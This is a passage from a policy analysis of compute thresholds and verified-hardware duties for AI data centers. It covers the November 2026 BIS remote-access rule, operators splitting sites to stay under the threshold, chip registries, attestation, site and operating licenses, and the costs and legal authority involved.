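The 12 million TPP threshold is the only one in the table that is both current US law and partly binding on data center operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, set it in an interim final rule published on November 19, 2026. An interim final rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

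The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals with rented computing. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Renting chips to Chinese companies therefore appeared lawful. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

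#### What triggers a license

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

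Whether a data center is above the line therefore depends on how much computing it provides to customers from restricted countries, not on its total size. Suppliers to a data center in Europe with 100,000 H100s and no such customers need no license under this control. A data center with only 1,000 H100s that rents all of them to a Chinese company is above the line. If that company rented only 700 of them, about 11.1 million TPP, the data center would be below it.

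According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data center whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a company from a restricted one, or provides models to it. It is less clear whether to count ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each separately or together. Each would be far below the threshold, but their combined total would exceed it. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers in some places to computing for "an entity" and in others to computing for "companies".

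If a data center begins to supply restricted companies above the line after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and that data centers run by US companies abroad are not exempt. Data centers that were supplying this much computing before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists among the open questions which factors the agency will consider and what happens to a data center that has applied but has no license when the 90 days end.

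The one exempt use is supplying computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The supplier must file a report, and the system must do nothing else. This exemption is uncertain, because Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a passage in the preamble that suggests operators serving such systems need a license after 90 days.

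#### Linked sites and diligence

The agency adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. If two linked sites each give a Chinese company 400 H100s, each site's 6.3 million TPP is below the threshold, but their combined 12.7 million exceeds it.

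A data center has to investigate its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Its supplier must then obtain enough information about those checks to show that no license is needed. If the data center refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. So a data center that wants more chips has a strong reason to cooperate, even if American officials have no access to its offices. Katten advises operators to track the computing each customer group receives across linked sites, and to write contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator audit and suspend customers.

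The rule also requires suppliers to get a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. If the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the supplier instead reports to BIS monthly. The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers is outside the controls.

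#### No sign of a hardware requirement

BIS's summary of the rule describes licenses, customer checks and reports, but no feature that a chip must have. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), a longer section-by-section account, does not mention one either. It uses the word "attestation" for statements that foundries and packaging companies make about a finished chip. On this evidence, a data center could comply using chips that have no verification features, and the agency would rely on records that companies keep about one another.

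The rule is still a useful model of how a regulator might count computing across several buildings and make the current holder of a chip responsible for it. Its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed the bill. A legislature that wanted to impose a duty on operators could avoid this dispute by explicitly granting the regulator that power.

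#### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The repeal removes the rule's division of countries into tiers, its worldwide license requirement, its control on the weights of advanced models, its exception for small orders, and a scheme that gave approved data centers easier access to chips. Parts of the controls that predate the rule remain. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

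Several limits in the repealed rule counted the hardware a company received or owned, regardless of who used it, which gives the rule one advantage over its replacement for a drafter. One condition allowed approved multinational operators to place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a list of favored countries, according to the text reproduced in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations. That computing power included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. A duty on operators would need to count hardware in much the same way.

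### Hard cases

Suppose a legislature uses the 12 million figure but applies it to installed capacity. Its operator duty would then cover anyone who controls chips totaling more than 12 million TPP at one site or across linked sites.

An operator with 750 H100s has 11,874,000 TPP and is not covered by the rule. Adding one eight-chip server brings the total to 12,000,656, and every chip at the site must then be verified hardware. Some operators will stop at 750 chips. The law could make this change less abrupt by phasing in the requirement, or it could require sites at half the threshold to report their capacity so that the regulator knows which ones are close to it. It could also count rated capacity, as H.R. 9183 does, which would cover a site that has the power supply for 5,000 chips but has installed only 750. That would be hard on an operator whose expansion falls through. A single site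 just under the rule's threshold is a minor problem, since it would need about a year to complete a training run at the EU threshold.

A more serious case is a single owner with twenty sites of 500 H100s each. Each site has 7.9 million TPP, and together they have 158 million. The test for linked sites covers them if they share work. Otherwise, the rule would need an ownership test, which adds up all the computing power that a company and its affiliates control. But an ownership test would also cover a telephone company that keeps one eight-chip server in each of 200 exchanges to answer customers' questions. Its servers total 25 million TPP, though it has no practical way to train a large model on them. A sensible draft would combine the tests, adding up an owner's sites only if each exceeds some modest size or if fast links join them.

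Many data centers are run by landlords who supply the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. If ten unrelated tenants have 200 H100s each, the building holds 2,000, but no tenant is near the threshold. A threshold in megawatts would cover the building and might put the duty on the landlord, who cannot replace a tenant's chips. Putting the duty on whoever controls the chips would assign it to the right company, but in this example it would miss all ten tenants. This is acceptable if they really are unrelated. The landlord knows who the tenants are and how much power each one uses, so the law could require the landlord to report both, and the regulator could look for tenants with a common owner. Landlords also have some leverage over tenants. Megaspeed's landlord, for example, ended its contract with the company.

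Operators of clusters that only run finished models will ask for an exemption. A capacity test would cover them because the same chips could train a model next month. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems shows how an exemption based on use might look, but it is fragile because it depends on the supplier's report that the system does nothing else. BIS also treats running advanced models as a risk, and its preamble refers to computing power for training "or running" them. It would be safer to exempt a physical arrangement that an inspector can check, such as small groups of chips with only slow connections between them. Many operators would still have to pay for evidence about training they never intended to do, and the amount would depend on the duties attached to the threshold.

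A duty on data centers in the United States would not cover a site in Malaysia that an American company runs for customers in Ohio, although the work and the profits are American. Congress could extend the duty to American companies' sites anywhere, as the November rule does for its own license requirement, but it would then have to rely on host countries to admit inspectors. The duty would still not cover foreign operators serving the same customers unless the law also required American customers to rent only from verified sites, and small customers have little means of checking that. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the president has recently raised possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, but that it is unclear what policy might follow.

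### Deliberate avoidance

These cases can arise innocently, but an operator could also stay below the threshold deliberately, most obviously by splitting its capacity into smaller sites or separate companies. Executive Order 14110 was vulnerable to such splitting because it counted only machines in a single data center. The November rule improves on this considerably by testing for linked sites, and its required checks on indirect ownership make shell companies less useful. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

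The word "linked" is the weak point. Practically every data center has an internet connection, so the test has to depend on how the operator uses that connection, which the operator can change in software after an inspection. A regulator could presume that sites under common control are linked unless the operator shows otherwise. Honest companies would also bear this burden of proof, but most could meet it with network records they already keep.

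Training across sites is harder to regulate when the sites have different owners. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 15 unrelated operators. None would exceed 12 million TPP, and none would necessarily know about the others. If the combined 10,500 chips lost no speed to distance and worked at 40 percent of peak, they would reach 10^25 operations in about four weeks. Slower connections between sites would reduce that speed, which is now the main protection against evading a site threshold this way. Better methods of training over slow links would weaken that protection. Aggregation by owner can't help, since only the developer knows the total. A law would also have to require developers to report large runs, using the training-run measure as a supplement to the site threshold. A dishonest developer could fail to report, so the regulator would also need operators' records to check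 against developers' reports.

Computing has already moved to other countries in response to export controls. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips as the United States tightened its restrictions on China, and that companies built data centers in those four countries to serve Chinese customers. This is weaker evidence that operators would move to avoid a requirement to use verified chips, because the Chinese customers faced a complete ban on buying the chips, and a company that only has to buy verified ones has much less reason to leave. Moving also requires finding power, land and permits in another country.

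The usual proposal for dealing with relocation is that allied countries pass matching rules. An exporting country can encourage this by making shipments conditional on such rules. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. But governments also compete for data center investment, and a country that gains from lax rules may wait to see whether the threats are serious. BIS adds a country to its list of five higher-risk countries only after the country attracts suspicion, so the list will always be somewhat out of date.

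### How much computing a line would capture

No public register lists the world's AI data centers with the chips in each, so the share above any threshold can only be estimated. A rough estimate can be made from the hardware figures for 2026 and an assumption about how capacity is distributed. The estimate here assumes that sites range from a single server at about 10 kilowatts to a campus of 1,000 MW, which spans five factors of ten. The low threshold is 12 million TPP applied to site capacity, or a site of about 1 MW with H100s. The high threshold is the 50 MW in H.R. 9183.

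If each tenfold range of site size holds the same amount of computing, sites above 1 MW have 60 percent of the total and sites above 50 MW have 26 percent. But large companies have been building very large sites, so capacity is more plausibly concentrated at the top of the range. If each tenfold range holds three times as much computing as the one below it, a 1 MW threshold would cover 97 percent of the total and a 50 MW threshold would cover 76 percent.

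| Assumption | Above 1 MW | Above 50 MW | Sites covered by the low line, compared with the high line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity spread evenly | 60% | 26% | About 53 times as many |
| Capacity concentrated in large sites | 97% | 76% | About 10 times as many |

Coverage is much more uncertain under the high line than under the low line because it depends heavily on how many mid-sized sites exist. With the low line, however, a regulator would have to oversee at least ten times as many sites. If capacity is as concentrated as in the second row, those extra sites add about 21 percentage points of coverage, and a regulator with few inspectors might reasonably start at 50 MW and lower the line later. H.R. 9183 would help by requiring annual reports and making most of their contents public. But the reports would cover only sites above 50 MW, and the missing figure is the number of smaller sites.

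These percentages are shares of the world's computing capacity, not of chip sales. If countries with the duty held three-quarters of that capacity, the low line would cover at most 73 percent of the world total on the more favorable assumption, and the high line at most 57 percent. The share of a chipmaker's sales that the rule covers depends on who is buying chips this year, and that can differ a good deal from who already owns them.

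## What operators would have to do

An operator above the threshold could face any of four duties, listed here from least to most strict. It might have to register its chips with a regulator; support its reports with attestation (statements signed by the chips); use only certified hardware as a condition of a site license, the legal permission to run a large data center; or run only chips that hold an operating license. Registration works with any chip, but the other duties need chips that can sign statements or check signed permissions. If a chip can't, the operator's report has a gap under the second duty, the site may not lawfully open under the third, and the machine won't run under the fourth.

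### Registering chips

Under a registration duty, the operator files a list of its accelerators and updates it when chips arrive, leave or break. Under Executive Order 14110, anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster above the order's threshold had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, but did not have to file a full list of its chips.

The November 2026 export rule requires more detailed reports, but from suppliers rather than operators. Suppliers that ship advanced chips to American-owned companies in the five higher-risk countries must report each month the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review. An operator's registry could use the same fields and add serial numbers. Without serial numbers, an inspector can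 compare totals but can't tell whether someone has swapped one chip for another.

Malaysia may introduce a similar requirement. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could use each figure as a rough check on the other. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling, the site should draw about 14 megawatts at full load. If it steadily draws 20 megawatts, the extra 6 megawatts could power about 4,300 more chips, or other equipment that the operator should be able to show the inspector.

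*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-technology way to check a registry. Inspectors visit the data center, count the chips and set up security cameras to ensure that declared chips don't leave. This could begin immediately if the operator lets them in. The first inventory can come from operators' own reports, confirmed by inspection, or from monitoring the factories that make the chips. Whistleblower programs and interviews would also help, because technicians would know about any undeclared chips they had installed.

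The same work recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because training one model across separate sites is becoming easier, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and only a few companies make the chips. Each registry entry should therefore follow its chip when the chip moves to another building or owner. The registry can then be checked against the chipmaker's sales records. If Nvidia sold an operator 10,000 chips and the operator registered 9,200, someone would have to account for the other 800.

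An operator would probably be fined for a late or false registry entry, and a missing chip would lead to an inquiry, but the chip would keep working. The registry doesn't record a chip's firmware or workload. Stricter duties still depend on it, because if an operator has 10,000 chips and only 9,200 send signed reports, those reports don't show that the other 800 exist.

### Reporting with attested evidence

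An attested report contains the same inventory and signed statements from the chips. The regulator, or an auditor it approves, sends fresh challenges at intervals, and the operator returns the chips' signed replies. An operator can no longer invent a chip or misstate its firmware just by typing a false entry.

Some chips will fail to reply even when the operator has followed the rules. If 1 percent of a 50,000-chip fleet is out of service on a typical day, 500 chips will not reply, and a rule that treated each missed reply as an offense would be unworkable. A better rule might require every chip to reply at least once every 30 days. If a chip missed that deadline, the operator would have to show an inspector the chip, a repair record or proof of sale. An operator that could not do so could be fined.

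The closest working example is Nvidia's sales policy. Nvidia is requiring some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks their chips' locations and verifies which chips they have for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

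Fleet Intelligence uses a program on each server that sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the integrity check uses its attestation service and its lists of approved firmware. The program can't change the server's settings, and Nvidia has published its code so that others can audit it, according to Converge Digest. Operators pay nothing for the service.

This shows that a large operator could file attested reports without building its own system. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because Nvidia has not disclosed any specific procedure or penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in keeping those companies as customers. A legislature could require the same kind of evidence and set a legal penalty for noncompliance, but the regulator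 would still need its own access to the signed results.

Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence runs on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but supports GPU attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator with both Hopper and newer chips would see them all in one inventory, but only some would have signed evidence. A law has to state which entries count as verified.

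Operators would have to do much more to provide evidence about their workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a verifier could repeat part of an operator's declared work in a data center that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Temporary access to the code could also give the verifier correctly labeled examples for learning to classify jobs by their power use and other external measurements. But the paper calls a mutually trusted facility "a tall order", so an early domestic rule should leave workloads out of attested reports.

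### Certified hardware as a condition of a site license

Under a site license, the operator would have to satisfy the regulator before switching on the data center. Its application would contain the inventory, a certificate for each model of accelerator and server, a plan of the network, and consent to inspections. An independent laboratory would test each model once against the standard. The regulator would then use attestation to confirm that the installed chips match the certified model and run approved firmware.

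If they don't match, the regulator can refuse the license, order the operator to switch off the uncertified chips or, as a last resort, suspend the whole site. Running an unverified chip is an offense even if the operator discloses it, whereas a reporting duty would require only the disclosure.

#### Article 24 of NIS2

Article 24 of NIS2, the European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, already lets member states require important organizations to use particular technology products certified under European cybersecurity schemes. The European Commission can also impose such a requirement on categories of organizations across the Union if it finds their security insufficient. NIS2 covers providers of cloud computing and data center services, among other sectors.

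Article 24 applies to products an organization buys and to those it develops itself, so a member state could in principle require a certificate for an in-house chip such as Google's TPU, which never goes on sale. But the directive's definition of a data center service excludes data centers that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes. An AI developer training models in its own building might not be covered unless it also sold cloud services or came under NIS2 for another reason.

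NIS2 is about cybersecurity, and certification under it need not include the claims an AI regulator wants. An accelerator might be certified as resistant to intruders, for example, without having to report its location. Member states would first need security requirements for accelerators that include attestation. National authorities could then enforce the duty through the inspections and audits that NIS2 already provides for. For the largest organizations in the most critical sectors, the maximum fine for breaching the directive's security duties must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

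#### Defense contracts and export approvals

A government can also impose conditions as a customer. Section 1513 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI it buys, and to include it in contracts. The framework covers supply-chain risks and tampering, among other subjects. The department could use it to ask for attested accelerators, but the section doesn't order it to. A company that fails a contract condition can lose the contract but still run the same chips for other customers.

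US export policy has used a similar bargain. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule had two authorizations for data centers, one for companies operating in many countries and one limited to a single country. Each had its own access and security conditions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An operator that disliked the conditions could apply for ordinary licenses instead.

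Under the November rule, a supplier whose shipment needs no license must still warn the recipient that certain later uses will need one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A certified-hardware law could require suppliers to give buyers a similar notice, stating whether a chip has a certificate and how large a site must be before its chips need one. Operators could not then claim that they learned of the duty only after installing the chips.

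#### Monitored sites in treaty proposals

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow clusters above its very low threshold only at declared, monitored sites. Operators would have to declare each cluster and admit the monitors, and a cluster anywhere else would be a violation whatever its chips were doing. This is stricter than certification in some respects. But monitoring can replace features in the chip, so operators could keep using old accelerators without attestation as long as they were monitored.

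*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a practical reason for gathering chips in fewer places: fewer governments then have to take part for verification to succeed.

### Running only licensed chips

The operator would apply for an operating license for each chip or batch of chips, giving the chips' identities, the site, and the use and period requested. A licensing authority would sign the license. A chip without a valid license would stop or slow down, so nobody would have to visit the data center to enforce the license requirement.

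Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House science committee, plans to introduce legislation requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would do so in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Infobae adds that each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. By contrast, the Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, could help locate a diverted chip but could not disable it.

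In 2025, Foster announced a bill to track exported chips and prevent them from starting without the proper export license. It would have given the Commerce Department six months to write regulations requiring the technology, according to Reuters. A general license to operate could go much further by also covering American chips in American data centers. Foster's public description of his new bill doesn't specify whether it would go that far, who would issue the licenses or how long they would last.

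It also doesn't establish that the technology is ready. Foster says Nvidia's representatives reacted to the Chip Security Act's requirements, which concern location, with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, has called even these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Even if a company can locate its chips, it may still be years from building a license check that resists an attacker with physical access.

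O'Gara and colleagues present operating licenses as an option for a future in which AI's risks justify them, or for dealing with less trusted parties.

A shorter license would stop a diverted chip sooner but leave operators more exposed if the licensing authority couldn't issue renewals. Suppose 50,000 chips have 30-day licenses that expire evenly through the month. A diverted chip would stop within 30 days, but if a cyberattack kept the authority from signing licenses, about 1,667 chips would lose permission to run every day. Letting operators renew ten days early would give the authority ten days to recover before the first chip stopped. With a one-year license, a smuggler could use a diverted chip for up to a year.

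The next table shows how near each text or proposal comes to requiring verified hardware.

| Text or proposal | Closest duty | Does it demand verified hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Registration | No |
| Malaysia's announced disclosures | Registration | No |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence policy | Attested reports | Partly, through the seller's terms |
| November 2026 export rule | Site license | No, the license depends on customers |
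| Draft treaty on artificial superintelligence | Site license | No, monitoring can take its place |
| Section 1513, US defense act | Certified hardware | No, but the department could add it to contracts |
| NIS2, Article 24 | Certified hardware | Yes, if authorities use the power for accelerators |
| Foster's announced bill | Operating license | Yes, as he describes it |

None of these texts currently bars a commercial operator from running an unverified accelerator. NIS2 comes closest in legal form, and Foster's plan in purpose.

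### A site with 25,000 older chips

A certified-hardware condition is simplest for a data center that hasn't been built yet. Suppose it instead takes effect at an existing site with 25,000 B200s and 25,000 older H100s. The B200s would pass. The H100s might also pass if the standard required only identity and firmware checks, but they would fail if it also required a location check through a tool that doesn't yet support attestation on the H100.

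Together, the site's H100s are too powerful for the regulator to treat as a remnant. They make up half the site's chips, and their 396 million TPP is about 31 percent of its 1,296 million total and 33 times the November rule's 12 million. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they could complete a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days.

**Exemption.** The regulator could let the operator keep using the H100s without certification. This costs the operator almost nothing, but it leaves the chips' firmware, location and work unverified. It also encourages any operator with work to hide to run it on old chips. The problem shrinks slowly as the chips wear out. If the operator retires 5,000 a year, 10,000 will remain after three years, enough to complete a threshold-sized run in about 29 days. An exemption should at least require registration and end when a chip changes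 hands. Otherwise, old chips will become more valuable because they are exempt.

A software update is the cheapest way to bring the H100s up to the standard. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia was planning a location feature for Blackwell and exploring ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for such checks, says working prototypes already run on H100s. If an update succeeded, the H100s would provide the same evidence as the B200s, but workloads would remain unverified on both. Ampere chips would be harder to support because the planned feature relies on confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with Hopper.

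The alternative is to add a separate secure processor to each older machine. With eight chips per server, the site has 3,125 servers to modify. If technicians could finish 25 a day, the work would take 125 working days, with part of the site out of service throughout. An independent observer would have to watch the installation, because the technicians fitting the processors would be well placed to defeat them.

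**Phase-out.** The regulator could set a date after which the operator may no longer run H100s. Until then, the gap is the same as under an exemption. Afterward, every accelerator left at the site is certified. Replacing the lost TPP would take about 11,000 new B200s, which would cost $440 million before servers and installation, assuming $40,000 each. The operator would have spent some of this anyway a few years later.

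The operator would probably sell the old chips, and 25,000 H100s could equip 33 sites with 757 chips each, putting each site just below 12 million TPP. A phase-out therefore has to include a record of who buys the chips or proof that they were destroyed. Otherwise, unverified chips that were in one known building could end up in places the regulator doesn't know about.

**External monitoring.** Inspectors could leave the H100s as they are and monitor the equipment around them. Counts, seals and cameras would show whether chips had left the room. The operator could also divide the H100s into groups of 128 with slow outside connections, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests. This would need only minor changes to existing technology. One group running at 40 percent of peak speed would need more than six years to reach 10^25 operations.

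This choice suits an operator that has moved its training to the B200s and wants to use the H100s only to serve finished models. It leaves firmware and the programs inside each group unverified. It also depends on the connections staying slow, which inspectors would have to confirm repeatedly.

| Treatment of the H100s | What remains unverified | Main cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Firmware, location and workload, until the chips retire | Almost none |
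| Software retrofit | Workload | Testing and short interruptions |
| Hardware retrofit | Workload, unless the added processor can also monitor it | Months of work on 3,125 servers |
| Phase-out | Everything until the deadline, then the chips' next use elsewhere | Early replacement |
| External monitoring | Firmware and programs inside each group | Loss of large-scale training on these chips |

A sensible rule would combine several treatments at one site. It could require the operator to register all the H100s on the first day, install the software update once independent testers had approved it, and put the remaining chips in small groups with slow connections. A phase-out date would then be necessary only for older chips that the operator wanted to keep using for large training runs. Exempting chips is the hardest option to justify, because those chips are fully capable of the activity the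 rule is meant to detect.

### Authority over domestic operators

American export law is a poor basis for requiring verified hardware in domestic data centers, because an American company that buys accelerators for a building in Ohio exports nothing. Even for data centers abroad, WilmerHale questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the November rule. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give the remote access rules an explicit basis in statute. The Remote Access Security Act would do this, but it addresses Chinese companies' use of overseas data centers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It would not settle what an operator in Ohio must install.

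Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act for its domestic reporting requirements. The Act lets the government collect information about industrial capacity, so it could plausibly support a registry, but it is a doubtful basis for banning uncertified hardware.

Congress would have to pass a new statute to require operators to use verified hardware, because an executive order or export rule could not create that duty. Regulating commercial data centers is well within Congress's power over interstate commerce. The statute would have to cover inspections as well as hardware, because American courts generally require a warrant to inspect a business that objects, with exceptions for closely regulated industries. Banning chips that operators had already bought would also invite claims for compensation, though a long transition would weaken those claims.

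### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

A registry shows how much computing power each company has and where it is, which both rivals and thieves would like to know. Evidence about workloads can reveal when a company is training a model and how large the model is. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed mechanisms for surveillance, and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. They call for rules on how third parties may obtain information and act on it.

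The objection has little force against a narrow report. A chip that proves its identity and firmware reveals nothing about a customer's data, and a location check can show only the general area. The concern grows if a regulator takes everything a monitoring tool collects. Fleet Intelligence gathers data on processors, networking, power and temperature as well as attestation results, according to Converge Digest. Power and network data can help identify AI training. A law could require operators to submit only the signed fields the regulator needs and forbid the regulator to request the rest without a specific reason. Registry entries should be confidential, and only national or regional totals should be public.

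Location features worry foreign customers. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether these features could provide a back door into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Open code and independent testing can address part of this concern, but they can't reassure a customer who doesn't want an American authority to know where the chips are.

### Power over the license

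The most serious objection to operating licenses is the power they give whoever holds the signing key. The holder could stop one company's chips, or every company's, by declining to renew their licenses. A government might use that power against a political opponent or a foreign state. A chipmaker could threaten a customer that planned to buy from a competitor. A thief who obtained the key could issue valid licenses to smuggled chips.

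CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a later review.

One reply is to divide the authority among five independent bodies, each holding a key, and require signatures from any three for a valid license. A thief would then need three keys, and no single body could block a renewal. But any three bodies could still halt a site by not signing. The law could guard against this by making renewal automatic unless the authority had given written reasons for refusing and the operator had had a chance to challenge them in court. However, a smuggled chip might then also keep running during a court challenge.

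A site license gives the government a legal power similar to that of an operating license, but one that is slower to use. An official has to issue an order, the operator can ask a judge to suspend it, and somebody has to turn the machines off. For domestic companies with known addresses and much to lose, this delay is a good reason to prefer site licenses. The case for operating licenses is stronger for chips going to places where no inspector or court could enforce an order.

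### Cost to smaller operators

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If lawyers, audits and record-keeping cost an operator $2 million a year regardless of its size, that comes to $40 per chip at a site with 50,000 chips and $2,500 per chip at one with 800. Small operators are also more likely to buy used accelerators, which a certified-hardware requirement might make unusable. The rule could therefore reduce competition for the large cloud companies it was meant to restrain.

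O'Gara and colleagues reply that governance should concentrate on the few frontier developers, who typically use more than 100,000 H100s and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They consider this more practical and more desirable than regulating startups and academic researchers. Their answer is persuasive only if the law sets its threshold high enough to exclude smaller operators. A threshold of 12 million TPP would still cover the 800-chip operator.

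The legislature could instead impose stricter duties on larger sites. Operators above the low threshold would register their chips, those with several thousand would file attested reports, and only the largest would need certified hardware. The 800-chip operator would then file an inventory it probably already keeps for its insurer. Some unverified computing would remain at small sites, but the regulator could use the registry to see how much there was and who owned it.

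## How regulated buyers change a chipmaker's decision

If the duty to use verified hardware fell only on data center operators, a chipmaker that ignored it would break no law and would risk only lost sales. Whether it would redesign its chips depends on how much it expects to lose and how much adding verification would cost.

### Four kinds of demand for verified chips

Guaranteed demand is the sales that an operator duty reserves for compliant chips. The name is slightly misleading, because the duty sets no price and doesn't require operators to buy anything. If spending on AI chips halved, guaranteed demand would fall by about half too.

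An advance market commitment is a firmer promise. The Harvard Belfer Center's policy brief *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* defines it as a binding contract, usually offered by a government, that guarantees a viable first market for a product once it is developed. Companies pay for the development, and the sponsor pays only for a product that meets its specification. In an early example, five countries and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to speed development of a new vaccine.

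A government could make the same kind of offer for chips. It might promise an extra $2,000 for each of the first 100,000 accelerators with a certified location feature, at a cost of up to $200 million. A chipmaker could enforce that contract in court, but it couldn't stop a new legislature from repealing a requirement that data center operators use verified hardware.

According to the Belfer Center, these commitments work best when the basic research is complete, the technical milestones are clear, and there are enough competitors to try several approaches. Accelerators meet these conditions only partly. Engineers know how to build a location check, but few companies sell chips that can train a frontier model. A commitment might work better for a component that many smaller companies could try to build, such as a tamper-evident enclosure.

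In government purchasing, an agency buys chips for its own use and sets the terms, as the Defense Department could under section 1513. Unforced demand comes from customers who would pay for the feature even if no law or contract required it.

| Kind of demand | Why the buyer wants a verified chip | Who pays any extra cost | If no such chip exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed demand | The law bars it from using others | Operators and their customers | Operators stop installing chips, or the regulator gives way |
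| Advance market commitment | It has signed a contract to buy | The sponsor | The sponsor pays nothing |
| Government purchasing | Its own purchasing terms require one | The agency | The agency waits or changes its terms |
| Unforced demand | The feature is useful to it | The customer | The customer does without |

Requiring data center operators to use verified hardware costs the government little beyond enforcement, which makes it attractive to legislatures. But it is also the only one of the four options that can stop a private company from building a data center when chipmakers have no suitable hardware to sell.

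### What customers wanted without a law

Confidential computing is a useful test of demand without regulation because Nvidia built it when no rule required data center operators to use it. Nvidia can advertise it to customers who rent chips, and cloud companies can charge for it.

Aarne says that commercial benefits are already helping to motivate this technology, mainly because customers trust a system more when they can check it. He adds that AI developers could use it to show regulators in real time that they were meeting security requirements, and that it could make deployment abroad more secure. But he doesn't name any customers who asked for the feature. The CNAS working paper of 2024 reported that leading AI developers wanted higher security standards, which is a broader request. Nvidia's sales don't show whether customers want the feature either, because H100 buyers get confidential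 computing even if they don't plan to use it.

The evidence suggests only that chipmakers will build attestation without legal pressure when it protects a paying customer. A location check mainly helps a government that suspects the customer, and a workload report may expose information the customer would rather keep private. Voluntary demand for confidential computing is therefore weak evidence that chipmakers would build location checks or workload reports without being required to.

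Some customers might want verification features even without a requirement. A bank might want proof that its data stays in a particular country, and a cloud company might want to know if a thief had moved its servers. A requirement changes a chip's design only if customers like these don't already give the chipmaker enough reason to build the feature.

### When building the feature pays

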